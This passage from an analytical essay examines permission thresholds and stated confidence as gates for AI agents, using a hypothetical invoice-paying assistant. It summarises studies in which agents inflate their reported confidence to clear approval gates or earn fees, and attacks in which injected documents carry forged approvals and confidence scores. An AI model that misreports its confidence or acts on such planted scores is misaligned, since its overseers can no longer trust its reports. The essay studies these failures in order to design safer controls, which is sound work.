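| Thresholds (high / medium / low risk) | RoBERTa: excess risk | RoBERTa: tasks blocked | RoBERTa: precision | Haiku: excess risk | Haiku: tasks blocked | Haiku: precision |
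|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for all | 0.65 | 22% | 0.898 | 1.12 | 11% | 0.848 |
| 0.8 for all | 0.42 | 27% | 0.941 | 0.67 | 22% | 0.895 |
| 0.7 / 0.5 / 0.3 | 0.63 | 21% | 0.897 | 1.12 | 11% | 0.842 |
| 0.6 / 0.4 / 0.2 | 0.72 | 18% | 0.885 | 1.26 | 11% | 0.816 |
| 0.5 / 0.3 / 0.1 | 0.97 | 16% | 0.832 | 2.88 | 10% | 0.697 |
| 0.8 / 0.6 / 0.4 | 0.53 | 21% | 0.915 | 0.91 | 14% | 0.865 |

Before the experiment, Noyan committed to a standard for real use: fewer than 10 percent of tasks blocked, and a precision of at least 0.90. Neither model met it at any setting. RoBERTa reached the required precision at two settings, where it blocked 21 and 27 percent of tasks. Haiku blocked fewer tasks but never reached a precision of 0.90. At its loosest setting, it narrowly missed the blocking limit, with exactly 10 percent of tasks blocked, and its precision fell to 0.697.

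Lowering the thresholds can add a lot of risk while helping few more tasks finish. When Haiku's thresholds went from 0.7 / 0.5 / 0.3 to 0.5 / 0.3 / 0.1, its excess risk more than doubled, and only one more task in a hundred got everything it needed. Setting a separate threshold for each tier made little difference in the middle of the range. With RoBERTa, 0.7 / 0.5 / 0.3 gave nearly the same results as 0.5 for every tier.

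Noyan recommends the setting 0.8 / 0.6 / 0.4 with RoBERTa as the best balance. He picked all six settings by hand, but we can work out the costs they imply. Suppose an unneeded permission has an expected cost of H and a blocked task costs K. Granting a permission is then worthwhile when the probability that it is necessary is above H/(H + K). A threshold of 0.8 therefore makes sense if an unneeded high-risk permission costs four times as much as a blocked task. If a blocked task costs 8 euros of someone's time, H would be 32 euros, which is the expected cost of a 0.8 percent chance per task of losing 4,000 euros. A company that thinks such losses are rarer should set a lower threshold.

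A few of the 15 permissions accounted for most of RoBERTa's mistakes with excess permissions. At the recommended setting, reading the database accounted for 25 percent of these mistakes and 34 percent of the excess risk. In a trial, Noyan replaced the classifier's decision about external email with a fixed list of permitted cases, which worked better than moving the thresholds. Precision rose from 0.915 to 0.940 and the share of blocked tasks fell from 21 to 18 percent, but the result was still far from the standard. Noyan argues that the remaining errors come mainly from permissions that are too broad. "Read the database" covers both harmless and confidential records, so no threshold can separate the two, but splitting the permission could.

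The main result in the paper's summary sounds better than the results in its table. Compared with granting everything, the classifier and the limits on each department's role together removed 84.4 percent of the risk points, while the role limits alone removed 27.9 percent. This measure also counts needed permissions that the system wrongly withheld, so a system that granted nothing would score 100 percent.

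Noyan also wrote rules against dangerous pairs of permissions, such as reading an uploaded file and making web requests. The rules had no effect behind the trained classifier, which never granted a forbidden pair. When he applied them to each department's full set of permissions, as if the classifier had failed, they blocked between 6 and 31 percent of legitimate tasks in three departments. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 didn't use both permissions in the pair. Blocking the second permission only when the agent tries to use it would therefore be better. Noyan proposes this but hasn't tested it.

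The percentages are rough because there were only 100 test tasks. For example, a measured rate of 21 percent is compatible with a true rate from about 14 to 30 percent. All the tasks were synthetic and legitimate, so the results measure how often thresholds interfere with honest work, but not how well they resist an attacker trying to obtain a permission.

### When a small change blocks everything

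Raising a threshold may have no effect over a wide range and then block all legitimate work at once. *Cross-Evidence Authorization State Learning for Runtime Detection of Broken Object-Level Authorization* (Lin, Cheng and Mao, 2026) gives an example from web security that involves no AI agent. The software it studies watches a web application's traffic and must infer whether a user may open or change a certain record, without access to the application's own list of permissions.

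The software treats an action as authorised when two independent sources of evidence support it, and it ignores any source whose quality score is below a minimum. In a simulation with 64,400 requests, it flagged every unauthorised request, but also 33.65 percent of the legitimate ones, nearly all for review.

Lin and colleagues then raised the minimum quality from 0.60 to 0.95, and the results did not change. At 0.98, the software sent every legitimate request to review. The two sources in the simulation scored about 0.9798 and 0.9519, so a minimum of 0.98 excluded both. Because the software needs two sources, any minimum above 0.9519 should have the same effect.

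The same thing happened with another threshold, for the strength of the evidence as a whole. Here the two sources support a single claim, so agreement should raise the total. If they err independently, the chance that both are wrong is the product of their separate chances:

1 − (1 − 0.9798) × (1 − 0.9519) ≈ 0.999

A threshold of 0.75 for this total caused no problems, but a threshold of 0.9995 again sent every legitimate request to review because no request could reach it.

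An operator should therefore look at the scores of real inputs before choosing a threshold. If clean invoices from known suppliers score between 0.90 and 0.94 because of how the scoring software works, an employee has to check all of them at a threshold of 0.95. Before it can use the threshold of 0.998 that follows from costs, the company has to find out how often invoices with a score of 0.94 are correct. Lin and colleagues warn that their quality values are simulation settings, not probabilities that hold for other applications.

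### Inputs chosen because they score well

The main objection to using thresholds for security is that accuracy measured on ordinary inputs is a poor guide to accuracy on inputs that an attacker chose because they score well. Suppose 1,000 invoices of 4,000 euros each passed the assistant's checks last year and 999 were correct. That rate of 0.999 is above the threshold of 0.998. With the costs used earlier, the company gained 39,960 euros from the correct payments and lost 4,000 euros on the wrong one.

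This year a thief works out how the scoring software rates invoices and also gets ten forged ones through. Of 1,010 payments, 11 are now wrong, so the share of correct payments falls to 98.9 percent, and the losses of 44,000 euros exceed the gains. The threshold and the genuine invoices are the same as before. Raising the threshold could make matters worse, because it would exclude genuine invoices that are blurred but still admit the forgeries, which the thief designed to score well.

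Both groups that proposed the untested rules recognise the problem. Shi and colleagues write that an attacker shouldn't be able to fake low uncertainty, and list this as a challenge for future research. Fleming and colleagues leave for later work any defence against injected text that manipulates the judge's estimates of risk or uncertainty. Under their rule, a judge misled into low estimates would approve the request with no human involved.

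*STARS* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for the objection. The paper scored the risk of calls to skills, which are tools that a user can install for an agent. One score was static, depending only on the skill's permissions, description and publisher. Another also depended on the user's request and what the agent had read so far. The paper tested the scores on 450 calls of familiar kinds and 450 from cases of indirect prompt injection, a type of attack kept out of the earlier data.

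On the familiar calls, the static score tied for the best calibration, meaning that its values were closest on average to the benchmark's risk levels. On the injection cases, it was worse than random selection for deciding which calls to review. High-risk calls made up 36.4 percent of that set, but only 8.3 percent of the tenth that the static score rated most dangerous. For the score that took account of context, the figure was 53.3 percent. Nobody had designed these attacks to fool the static score, so a determined attacker could presumably fool it more often.

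Zhang and colleagues also tested an "allow, ask or block" rule on a weighted average of the two scores. With high cut-offs, the rule caught 15.7 percent of malicious calls in the injection cases, blocked no harmless ones, and let the agent complete 88.9 percent of its tasks. With low cut-offs and somewhat different weights, it caught 51.9 percent but blocked 33.8 percent of harmless calls, and task completion fell to 51.3 percent. Neither version would be acceptable for payments. If a score separates good calls from bad ones poorly, moving the cut-offs reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other.

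Tests without attackers can favour a weaker rule. When Lin and colleagues required one source of evidence instead of two, the share of legitimate requests flagged fell from 33.65 to 15.39 percent, with no apparent loss of security. But their simulation contained no attacker who forged supporting evidence, and they note that the result doesn't show one source is safe. In another test, when they counted repeated observations from the same source as separate evidence, the software accepted every unauthorised relation it was meant to reject.

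### Sorting honest errors inside fixed limits

Thresholds are still useful despite this objection, because many wrong calls have no attacker behind them. Scanning software misreads a 1 as a 7, a supplier sends the same invoice twice, or an employee's request fits two open orders. Nobody chooses these errors for their scores, so their past frequency is a reasonable guide to their future frequency.

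Provenance should therefore set the limits of what the assistant may do, and scores should only make it more careful within those limits. A low score can turn "allow" into "ask", but a high score must never override a refusal based on provenance. Even an attacker who achieves a perfect score then gains only what the provenance rules already allow. The payment rule in AgentCap's banking policy follows this pattern by requiring both a trust score of at least 0.8 and support for the recipient from a trusted source.

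Such limits also make the thresholds easier to meet, because they reduce the loss from a mistake. If the account number must come from the register, a wrong amount still goes to Halden, which will normally return the excess. Suppose sorting this out costs 100 euros of staff time. The threshold for paying without a review then falls from 0.998 to 1 − 8/100 = 0.92. The company could support that figure with about 36 correct payments in a row, instead of 1,500.

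For the purchasing assistant, this leads to the following checks, in order:

1. If the account number doesn't match the supplier's entry in the register, hold the payment, whatever the scores.
2. If the amount is above a fixed limit, ask an employee.
3. Otherwise, estimate the probability that the amount is correct, from how clearly the software could read the invoice and whether it matches a purchase order. Pay above 0.92, ask between 0.2 and 0.92, and refuse below 0.2.

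The objection still applies to anything that an outsider controls and can profit from. Halden, or a dishonest employee there, would benefit from a slightly inflated invoice and could learn which amounts the assistant pays without asking. Past error rates don't protect against this, and the estimated loss of 100 euros would be too low because Halden would have no reason to return the excess. For suppliers without purchase orders, the company can also limit how much the assistant may pay each of them per month without a review. This limit doesn't depend on any score, so a dishonest supplier that keeps every invoice just below the threshold will still reach it soon.

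## Measuring whether the agent's confidence tracks its success

The purchasing assistant's payment rule depends on the probability that an amount is correct, but for a new supplier or an unusual invoice, the company has no past records from which to estimate it. The company could instead use the agent's stated confidence, which is the probability of success the agent reports. The harness can request this number with one extra line in the prompt, and the agent will give one for any task, even an unfamiliar one.

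An agent's confidence can be estimated from its token probabilities, or by running each step several times to see whether the answers agree. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, notes that most commercial models don't reveal those probabilities and that repeated runs multiply the cost and delay. Asking the agent to state its confidence avoids both problems, but the stated confidence is useful only if it matches how often the agent succeeds.

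### Calibration and ranking

Suppose an agent attempts N tasks. For task i, let p_i be the agent's stated confidence, and let y_i be 1 if the agent succeeds and 0 if it fails. Researchers commonly report three measures.

Expected calibration error groups tasks with similar confidence into bins, such as 0.8 to 0.9. In each bin b, which holds n_b tasks, it compares the average confidence with the share of tasks that succeeded:

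calibration error = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |success rate in b − average confidence in b|

The Brier score is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ_i (p_i − y_i)²

For both of these, zero is perfect. The third measure is the area under the ROC curve, or AUC, which measures discrimination. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half:

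AUC = P(p_i > p_j) + ½ P(p_i = p_j), where task i succeeded and task j failed

An AUC of 1 means that every success scored above every failure, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

An agent might state 0.9 confidence on 60 of 100 tasks and succeed on 33 of them, and state 0.6 on the other 40 and succeed on 2. A gate that passes everything at 0.9 or above would then pass work that is right 55 percent of the time. Using the earlier figures for a payment to a registered account (40 euros gained if it is right, 100 lost if it is wrong), the payments that pass would lose an average of 23 euros each, whereas they would earn 26 if they were right 90 percent of the time.

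The agent states 0.9 confidence on 60% of tasks and succeeds on 55% of those. It states 0.6 on the other 40% and succeeds on 5% of those. The calibration error is therefore 0.6 × 0.35 + 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.43. The Brier score is 0.36, which is worse than the 0.23 the agent would get by stating its overall success rate, 0.35, every time. But the AUC is 0.76, because tasks at 0.9 succeed eleven times as often as tasks at 0.6. The agent's confidence is useful for ranking tasks, although both stated values are wrong as probabilities. If the company read 0.9 as 0.55 and 0.6 as 0.05, the calibration error would fall to zero and the AUC would stay the same.

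A calibrated score can also be useless for ranking. If an agent succeeds on 35% of tasks and states 0.35 confidence on every one, it is perfectly calibrated, but its AUC is 0.5 and no threshold can separate its successes from its failures. A company that only needs to decide which payments to check first can rely on a good ranking alone. A company that compares the score with a threshold derived from costs, such as 0.92, also needs calibration.

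### Coding agents before, during and after the work

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 as coding agents on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of substantial software changes. After each attempt, a second agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success. The second agent could read the code but not run it.

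Some of these second agents saw only the task, before work started. Others saw the finished change and judged whether it was correct, and a third group had instructions to look for bugs first. The table shows their average estimates.

| Model and actual success rate | When the second agent judged | Average estimate | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex, 35% | Before the work | 70% | 0.35 | 0.62 |
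| | After the work | 73% | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| | After looking for bugs | 61% | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 22% | Before the work | 99% | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| | After the work | 77% | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| | After looking for bugs | 62% | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 27% | Before the work | 64% | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| | After the work | 61% | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| | After looking for bugs | 47% | 0.24 | 0.64 |

Every estimate was far too high, and the rankings were barely better than chance. Seeing the finished work didn't help. In one case, an agent that had seen only the task gave a 45 percent chance of success because the fix depended on the exact name of a browser setting. The agent that saw the finished change found it plausible and gave 82 percent, but the change failed. For all three models, AUC was lower after the work than before it, although with 100 tasks the difference could be due to chance.

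The researchers also asked for estimates a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through. Claude's average estimate fell from 58 to 37 to 17 percent. Its confidence fell slightly more on tasks that went on to succeed (46 points) than on those that failed (38 points), so a rule that stopped the agent when its confidence dropped would have stopped successful runs at least as often as failing ones.

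Asking the agent to look for bugs reduced the calibration error for all three models and raised the cost of a check from 23 to 52 cents. For GPT, the instruction lowered confidence estimates by almost the same amount for good and bad changes, so it did not make the agent better at telling them apart. For Gemini and Claude, it lowered the estimates more for bad changes, but the sample is too small to be sure.

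A second opinion from a different model may not help much either. In 87 percent of cases, all three models made the same prediction before the work started about whether a task would succeed, but only 13 percent of those shared predictions were correct.

The experiment has two limits that matter for the purchasing assistant. A separate agent that didn't take part in the work made the estimates, and the tasks were hard. The gap between confidence and success depends on the tasks as well as the model. For example, an assistant that states 77 percent confidence on routine invoices and gets 95 percent right would be underconfident. Kaddour and colleagues show that high confidence can accompany frequent failure, but their numbers can't be used to correct the confidence of an agent that does other work.

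### Search raises confidence in wrong answers

In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested whether the type of tool affects overconfidence. They compared three versions of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B: one without a tool, one given a tool and a prompt explaining it, and one trained with the tool through reinforcement learning. The tool was a search engine for factual questions and a Python interpreter for mathematics. They then averaged the stated confidence on the questions that all three versions got wrong.

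| Questions | Tool | No tool | Tool with prompt | Tool after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| HotpotQA | Search | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| MATH-500 | Code | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, and running code made it less confident in them. Xuan and colleagues suggest this is because faulty code often produces an error message, while a search returns something whether or not it contains the answer. The model may then treat having searched as a reason for confidence. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it, because the search questions and the mathematics problems differ in more than the tool. Running code also helped only modestly, since a confidence of 0.868 in wrong answers is still very high.

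A mailbox search has the same weakness, since it nearly always returns some email that mentions Halden. Comparing an account number with the register is more like running code, because it can fail visibly.

As a remedy, the researchers trained models with a reward that depends on both the answer and the confidence q, on a scale from 0 to 1:

- correct answer: 1 + β₁ × (1 − (1 − q)²)
- wrong answer: −β₂ × q²

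The positive constants β₁ and β₂ set how much the model's confidence affects the reward. Higher confidence raises the reward for a correct answer and lowers it for a wrong one. The reward is always at least 1 for a correct answer and at most 0 for a wrong one.

That gap prevents a problem with a simpler reward, which gives 1 for a correct answer and subtracts the squared error of the confidence. Under the simpler reward, correct and wrong answers both earn 0 when the model reports zero confidence, so a model can do tolerably well by answering wrongly and reporting zero confidence. With Qwen2.5-3B on Natural Questions, the simpler reward cut the calibration error from 0.528 to 0.091, but accuracy fell from 43.1 to 22.3 percent. The new reward cut the error only to 0.303, but it raised accuracy to 45.5 percent and the AUC from 0.600 to 0.699.

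The improvement carried over to a test not used in training, where the calibration error fell from 0.610 to 0.192. The training works, but the remaining average gap of 19 to 30 points between confidence and accuracy is still much too large for a payment threshold. Xuan and colleagues trained only models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, and a company that uses a commercial model through an API usually can't retrain it this way.

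*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) also rewarded confidence that matched the outcome, using a 7-billion-parameter agent in a simulated household. The agent learned to predict earlier which tasks it would fail, but not which attempts at the same task would fail. The assistant could use such a signal to send unusual invoices to an employee, but it would be less help in finding the one routine invoice the assistant had misread.

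### Useful rankings with wrong probabilities

Matsnev tested GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-v3.2-exp, GLM-4.7, Qwen3.5-35B and GPT-OSS-120B in a simulated shop (WebShop), a text-based household (ALFWorld) and copies of real websites (REAL). The agents stated their confidence at each step under three prompts, with 100 tasks for each combination. Confidence exceeded the success rate throughout. For GPT-5.1, the calibration error based on confidence at the last step ranged from 0.24 to 0.66.

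The ranking was often much better than the calibration. With the simplest prompt, GPT-5.1 had an AUC of 0.861 in the shop despite a calibration error of 0.484. But on the copied websites its AUC was 0.424, so failures tended to have slightly higher confidence than successes. When the prompt also showed the agent its earlier confidence statements, the AUC there was 0.705. So a company can't assume that a ranking tested on one kind of task, or with one prompt, will hold for another.

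A confidence score may have a high AUC even if the confidence values add nothing. In the household tasks, Matsnev took the geometric mean of GPT-5.1's confidence across all steps and got an AUC of 0.909. Replacing the confidence values with random numbers gave 0.916, and a score that used only the number of steps gave 0.957. Failed attempts took more steps, and the combined score fell as the steps added up. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) similarly found that, across four models and up to 50 steps per task, stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Before using an agent's confidence, a company should check whether it predicts errors better than a count of steps does.

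Lin and colleagues also show that accurate confidence at each step doesn't give accurate confidence in the whole task, because the task's success rate also depends on how often errors at different steps happen together. If a payment takes ten steps and each is right 95 percent of the time, the whole payment may be right anywhere from 50 to 95 percent of the time.

The most favourable evidence comes from *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which tested agents on difficult research questions using five open-weight models: two versions of Qwen3.5, GLM-4.7, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.6. Confidence at the final step predicted success with an average AUC of 0.85, better than measures based on token probabilities. Halfway through an attempt, no measure averaged above 0.60. The agents often switched lines of search, on average 8.5 times per attempt on one benchmark, so their earlier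 confidence concerned a path they later abandoned.

The final-step result differs sharply from the AUCs of 0.51 to 0.58 that Kaddour and colleagues found for judging finished code, probably in part because the tasks differ. An agent searching for an obscure fact can check whether a page fits all the clues, whereas a faulty code change can look as good as a correct one. Li and colleagues also asked for a confidence estimate from the agent that had done the search, which could draw on everything it had read. The purchasing assistant's work includes both kinds of task. Its confidence may well show whether it found Halden's October invoice, but is less likely to show whether the amount on that invoice is right.

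None of these four groups (Kaddour, Xuan, Matsnev and Li, with their colleagues) tested Claude Opus 5 or Opus 5.5, and newer models may behave differently. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (October 2026) gives a reason for caution, although it asked six frontier models to judge authors' ages, which is far from agent work. For five of the six, stated confidence either didn't predict whether an answer was correct or tended to be higher for wrong answers. Average confidence also differed widely and consistently between models. A company that replaces its assistant's model should therefore assume that a stated confidence of 0.9 no longer implies the same chance of success.

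### Confidence in success is not a measure of the input

A single confidence value can also mix up different kinds of doubt. An agent may be unsure because the task is hard or because the request is unclear, and asking the user would help only in the second case. Matsnev therefore had agents report separate scores for their confidence in the next action and their uncertainty about what the user wanted. If the uncertainty score reached 0.5, the agent had to ask for clarification.

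To test this, he removed details from half of the tasks in the shop and the household. In the household, GPT-5.1 asked about 26 percent of the incomplete requests when it reported only its confidence, and 48 percent when it reported both numbers. It also asked fewer unnecessary questions. In the shop, it still asked about only 11 percent of incomplete requests. Asking an agent separate questions can therefore work better than asking for a single score, though not reliably. Separate questions would be useful for an ambiguous request like "pay the bill".

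Neither number measures whether the documents are true. An employee might ask the assistant to pay an invoice that arrived by email, and the invoice might be forged. If the assistant reads the amount correctly and pays it as asked, it is right to state a confidence of 0.99 that it has done the task, even though the payment is wrong because nobody owed the money.

Better calibration about whether an assistant will carry out a payment request doesn't help measure whether the payment should be made. Suppose an assistant carries out 99 of every 100 payment requests exactly as asked, and 5 of every 100 invoices are forged. If its confidence is 0.99 for every request, it is perfectly calibrated about whether it will do what it was told. But only about 94 percent of the payments are correct, and the assistant is just as confident about the forged invoices, none of which should be paid.

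The company could instead define success as paying only what it owes, and ask the assistant for its confidence in that. This is the right quantity, but the assistant has to estimate it from evidence that the forger may have written. Shah and Ozgur's agents, for instance, kept stating high confidence when a false article misled them. Asking separately whether the invoice looks genuine may catch clumsy forgeries. The answer is an input score, which the company has to test against known forgeries because a record of completed payments doesn't show which invoices were forged.

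### Documents that bring their own score

An attacker can also write a confidence score into the input. Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) tested this in September in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, using a chain of agents that all ran gemma4:31b. A researcher agent retrieved a document and summarised it. A validator agent read the summary, without knowing its source, and decided whether to approve an action on a database of emails. The document contained a forged approval, a made-up confidence score and a false claim about its origin. The researchers ran the full set of 60 tasks, 36 safe and 24 unsafe, three times.

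The forged claims didn't get any unsafe tasks approved, but they led the validator to block 59 percent of the safe tasks in one set of runs and 49 percent in another. The researchers then added a filter, another call to the same model, which removed claims of approval or certainty from the summary. With the filter, the validator blocked only 7 percent of safe tasks, but it also approved 4 percent of the unsafe ones. A policy check outside the models stopped all of those unsafe tasks.

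The study is weak evidence about skilled attackers, because Safin and colleagues describe their forged claims as conspicuous and warn that subtler ones could get past both the validator and the filter. It does show that a score in a document can change a decision even when the model doesn't accept the score. An attacker might delay Halden's payments by getting text like "approved, confidence 0.99" into Halden's invoices.

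In another part of the experiment, the researchers replaced the validator with a program that approved everything and held the secret key for signing approvals. Without outside checks, every unsafe action went ahead. Checking signatures stopped none of these actions, because the signatures were valid, but an independent list of permitted actions stopped them all. A signature shows only who issued an approval, so a company still has to decide separately whether the action is allowed.

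The purchasing assistant's harness should take a confidence score only from the field where the agent reports it, and treat any score in an email as ordinary text. Under the label rule, even the agent's own score is untrusted once the agent has read an untrusted email, so, like any other score, it can be used only to make the assistant more careful.

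## Using confidence once permissions depend on it

An overconfident agent may simply be a poor judge of its own work. But if the purchasing assistant can pay an invoice without asking when it reports high enough confidence, it also gains by overstating that confidence. Training that rewards the assistant for acting alone will then favour reports of high confidence, accurate or not. Some fixes for poor judgement don't remove this incentive, so a company has to know which of the two problems it has.

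### How a gate rewards inflated confidence

Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, study an agent with two rewards. One is for accuracy, and falls with the squared gap between the reported confidence r and the true chance of success p. The other is the value of the task, which the agent earns only if the gate approves its report. Let w_C and w_A be the weights on accuracy and approval, let q(r) be the chance that the gate approves a report of r, and give every task a value of 1. Leaving out a term that doesn't depend on r, the expected payoff is

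V(r) = −w_C × (r − p)² + w_A × q(r)

Without the second term, the best report is the truth, r = p.

Suppose the chance of approval equals the report, so that q(r) = r and a task reported at 0.7 goes ahead 70 percent of the time. Each small increase in the report then adds the same amount to the approval reward, while the accuracy penalty grows faster and faster. The best report is where the two effects balance:

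−2w_C × (r − p) + w_A = 0, so r = p + w_A/(2w_C)

With w_A = 0.1 and w_C = 1, the agent overstates its chance of success by 0.05 on every task, with reports capped at 1. This does little harm, because the tasks stay in the same order and anyone who knows the weights can subtract the 0.05. But few companies would want this gate, since it approves a task with a 30 percent chance of success about a third of the time.

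Most gates use a sharp threshold t instead. An honest report below t costs nothing in accuracy and earns no approval. A report of exactly t earns w_A and costs w_C × (t − p)², and going higher than t only adds to the cost. The agent therefore does best to report t whenever

w_C × (t − p)² < w_A, that is, t − p < √(w_A/w_C)

With the same weights and a threshold of 0.9, the square root is about 0.316, so the agent reports 0.9 for every task whose true chance of success is between about 0.58 and 0.9. Below 0.58, the penalty for overstating outweighs the benefit of approval, and above 0.9, the honest report passes. A gate meant to admit only tasks with at least a 90 percent chance of success therefore admits some that fail four times in ten.

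The company could raise the threshold in response. Lovén and colleagues show that a threshold of s + √(w_A/w_C) admits exactly the tasks with a true chance of at least s, provided all tasks have the same value to the agent and the threshold doesn't exceed 1. With the weights above, a threshold of 0.92 would enforce a standard of 0.6. But a standard of 0.9 would need a threshold of 1.22, which no report can reach. The strictest standard that any threshold could enforce is about 0.68. Payments need a standard of 0.92 because of their costs, and enforcing it would require w_A to be less than 1 percent of w_C. A company that buys its model will rarely know either weight.

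It takes many past outcomes to detect inflated confidence. By the bound that Lovén and colleagues use, about 150 outcomes are enough to detect an overstatement of 0.2 with a 5 percent risk of error in each direction, but detecting an overstatement of 0.05 can take about 2,400.

### Helpfulness, calibration and autonomy

The paper's main theorem says that an agent behind such a gate can't have all three of these properties at once:

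- helpfulness, meaning that it chooses the most valuable action for every task;
- calibration, meaning that its report equals its true chance of success on every task;
- autonomy, meaning that it always acts without asking.

The theorem assumes that an honest report would be the single best one under the accuracy reward alone, and that for some tasks even the most valuable action has a true chance below the threshold. The model also assumes that the agent knows its own chances and the company doesn't.

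The proof is that if the best action has a 70 percent chance of success and the threshold is 0.9, an honest report fails the gate and the agent has to ask. The agent can keep any two of the three properties. The purchasing assistant could report 0.7 and ask an employee, report 0.9 and pay, or choose an action it is more confident in, such as saving a draft. The last option works only if there is a safer action for every task the gate would block.

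Stated this way, the theorem follows almost directly from its definitions, and a company that doesn't mind its agent sometimes asking loses nothing because of it. The incentive result matters more in practice, because it predicts which property will fail under training. Lovén and colleagues also prove that, for certain kinds of randomly varying reports, standard reinforcement learning pushes an honest agent towards reporting higher numbers. But with a sharp threshold, small departures from honesty earn no reward, so an honest agent may stay honest unless training happens to try much higher reports.

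The definition of calibration here is stricter than the one most audits use. An agent can pass those audits by reporting its overall success rate as its confidence on every task, but if that rate is above the threshold, the gate lets every task through.

### An experiment with 540 configurations

To test the incentive, Lovén and colleagues had a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, answer 100 arithmetic, factual and coding questions up to 32 times each. Software then used the payoff formula to choose one answer per question. The formula scored accuracy against the correct answers and added a bonus if the confidence cleared a threshold. They tested every combination of six answer counts per question, six bonus weights, three thresholds and five random seeds, for 540 configurations in total.

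When there was no bonus, choosing the best of 32 answers halved the Brier score (lower is better). With the largest bonus, the score was 41 percent worse than with no bonus. With a threshold of 0.7, about 66 percent of the selected answers to hard questions had a confidence between 0.7 and 0.8, compared with about 19 percent when the software took the first answer or chose among the 32 at random. The bonus therefore caused the concentration just above the threshold. All five hypotheses held again when the whole experiment was repeated with Gemma 2 9B and Yi 9B.

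These results support the formula but are weaker evidence about trained agents. The researchers' software selected answers using a rule that rewarded clearing the gate, so some inflation was almost certain. Lovén and colleagues did not train a model on the gate, which they leave to future work. They also measured confidence from the probabilities of the model's tokens because its stated confidence varied too little to be useful. In an earlier run, 93 percent of the selected answers came with a stated confidence of 1.0, and the rest with 0.95.

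### Models that have never met the gate

A model has no such incentive if nobody has trained or selected it on the gate. If a company connects a commercial model to a payment threshold of its own, the developer's training can't have rewarded the model for passing that threshold. The model may still be overconfident for other reasons, for instance because people who rated its answers preferred confident ones.

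But a company can create the incentive without noticing. If it tries ten prompts for the assistant and keeps the one that sends the fewest invoices to employees for review, it has selected for high confidence, much as the software in the experiment did. Choosing between models by how rarely they ask for review has the same effect. The company should instead compare versions by both the number of wrong payments they let through and the number of reviews they request.

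A prompt can also give a model an incentive to overstate its confidence. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) told a language model that it would earn a fee whenever a user delegated a task to it. They also told it its true chance of success, so poor self-knowledge could not explain a false report. The model, which had no training on this game, claimed high confidence on 56 percent of the tasks it would probably fail.

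In a second test, the model estimated its chances of answering multiple-choice mathematics questions correctly. When asked directly, it gave an average confidence of 82 percent and got 73 percent right. The game widened the gap between confidence and accuracy from about 10 to 19 points. It also cut the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers from 28.5 to 13.9 points, which made the reports less useful for ranking too. An operator's prompt to the assistant should therefore not mention fees, targets, approval rates or the confidence needed for a payment to go through.

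### Recalibrating and retraining

The simplest repair is to replace each stated confidence value with the success rate the company has observed for it. The agent in the earlier example was right on 33 of the 60 tasks it rated at 0.9, so its next 0.9 becomes 0.55, and its next 0.6 becomes 0.05 in the same way. Under the rule for payment amounts, an employee reviews payments with values between 0.2 and 0.92, and lower values are refused. A payment at 0.55 therefore goes to an employee, and one at 0.05 is refused. With only 60 tasks, the true success rate for the 0.9 ratings could be anywhere from about 42 to 67 percent, but even 67 percent is far below the 0.92 threshold.

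The company can recalibrate without access to the model, using only a record of outcomes that includes the payments an employee checked. It has to start a new record when it changes the model or when the kind of invoices it receives changes. If the only problem is overconfidence, recalibration is the first fix to try.

Recalibration can't undo deliberate inflation. If an agent reports 0.9 both for tasks where its confidence was 0.6 and for tasks where it was 0.89, recalibration can only replace all those reports with the same average. Arghal and colleagues calculated that, under the reporting behaviour they measured, a user who took the reports at face value lost 68 percent of what she would have gained with an honest agent. A user who knew exactly how the agent distorted its reports, and made the best possible decisions, could recover only 29 percent of that loss.

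Training on outcomes is meant to improve the confidence reports themselves. The household agent in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* stated its confidence c at every step and received a reward of 1 − (c − Y)² for each statement, where Y was 1 if the attempt eventually succeeded and 0 if it failed. Training reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version of the reward, without lowering task success.

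Much of that gain came from the agent lowering its average confidence from 48 percent to between 8 and 16 percent, when only 6 percent of all steps belonged to successful attempts. The agent improved less at ranking steps by their chance of success. Among the 10 percent of early steps with the highest confidence, the share that led to success rose from 49 percent to between 56 and 66 percent. An agent that fails at least a third of the time when it is most confident isn't ready to make payments alone. The live tests also used only text-based simulations.

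The reward in that study included nothing for approval, so it gave the agent no reason to inflate its confidence. If a developer adds the same accuracy term to training that already rewards the agent for acting alone, the result is the combined reward that Lovén and colleagues analyse. The accuracy term limits the inflation but doesn't remove it.

### Agreement, conformal thresholds and separate estimators

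Instead of relying on the confidence a model states, a company can run the task several times and compare the answers. If five runs read the same amount from a scanned invoice, the reading is probably more reliable than if they give three different amounts. But agreement between runs, like agreement between copied documents, adds no evidence when they share the cause of an error. If a smudge makes one run read a 1 as a 7, the others will probably do the same. Different models can share errors too, as Kaddour and colleagues found with their three coding agents. Selecting models for agreement can also reward a model that makes the same mistake every time.

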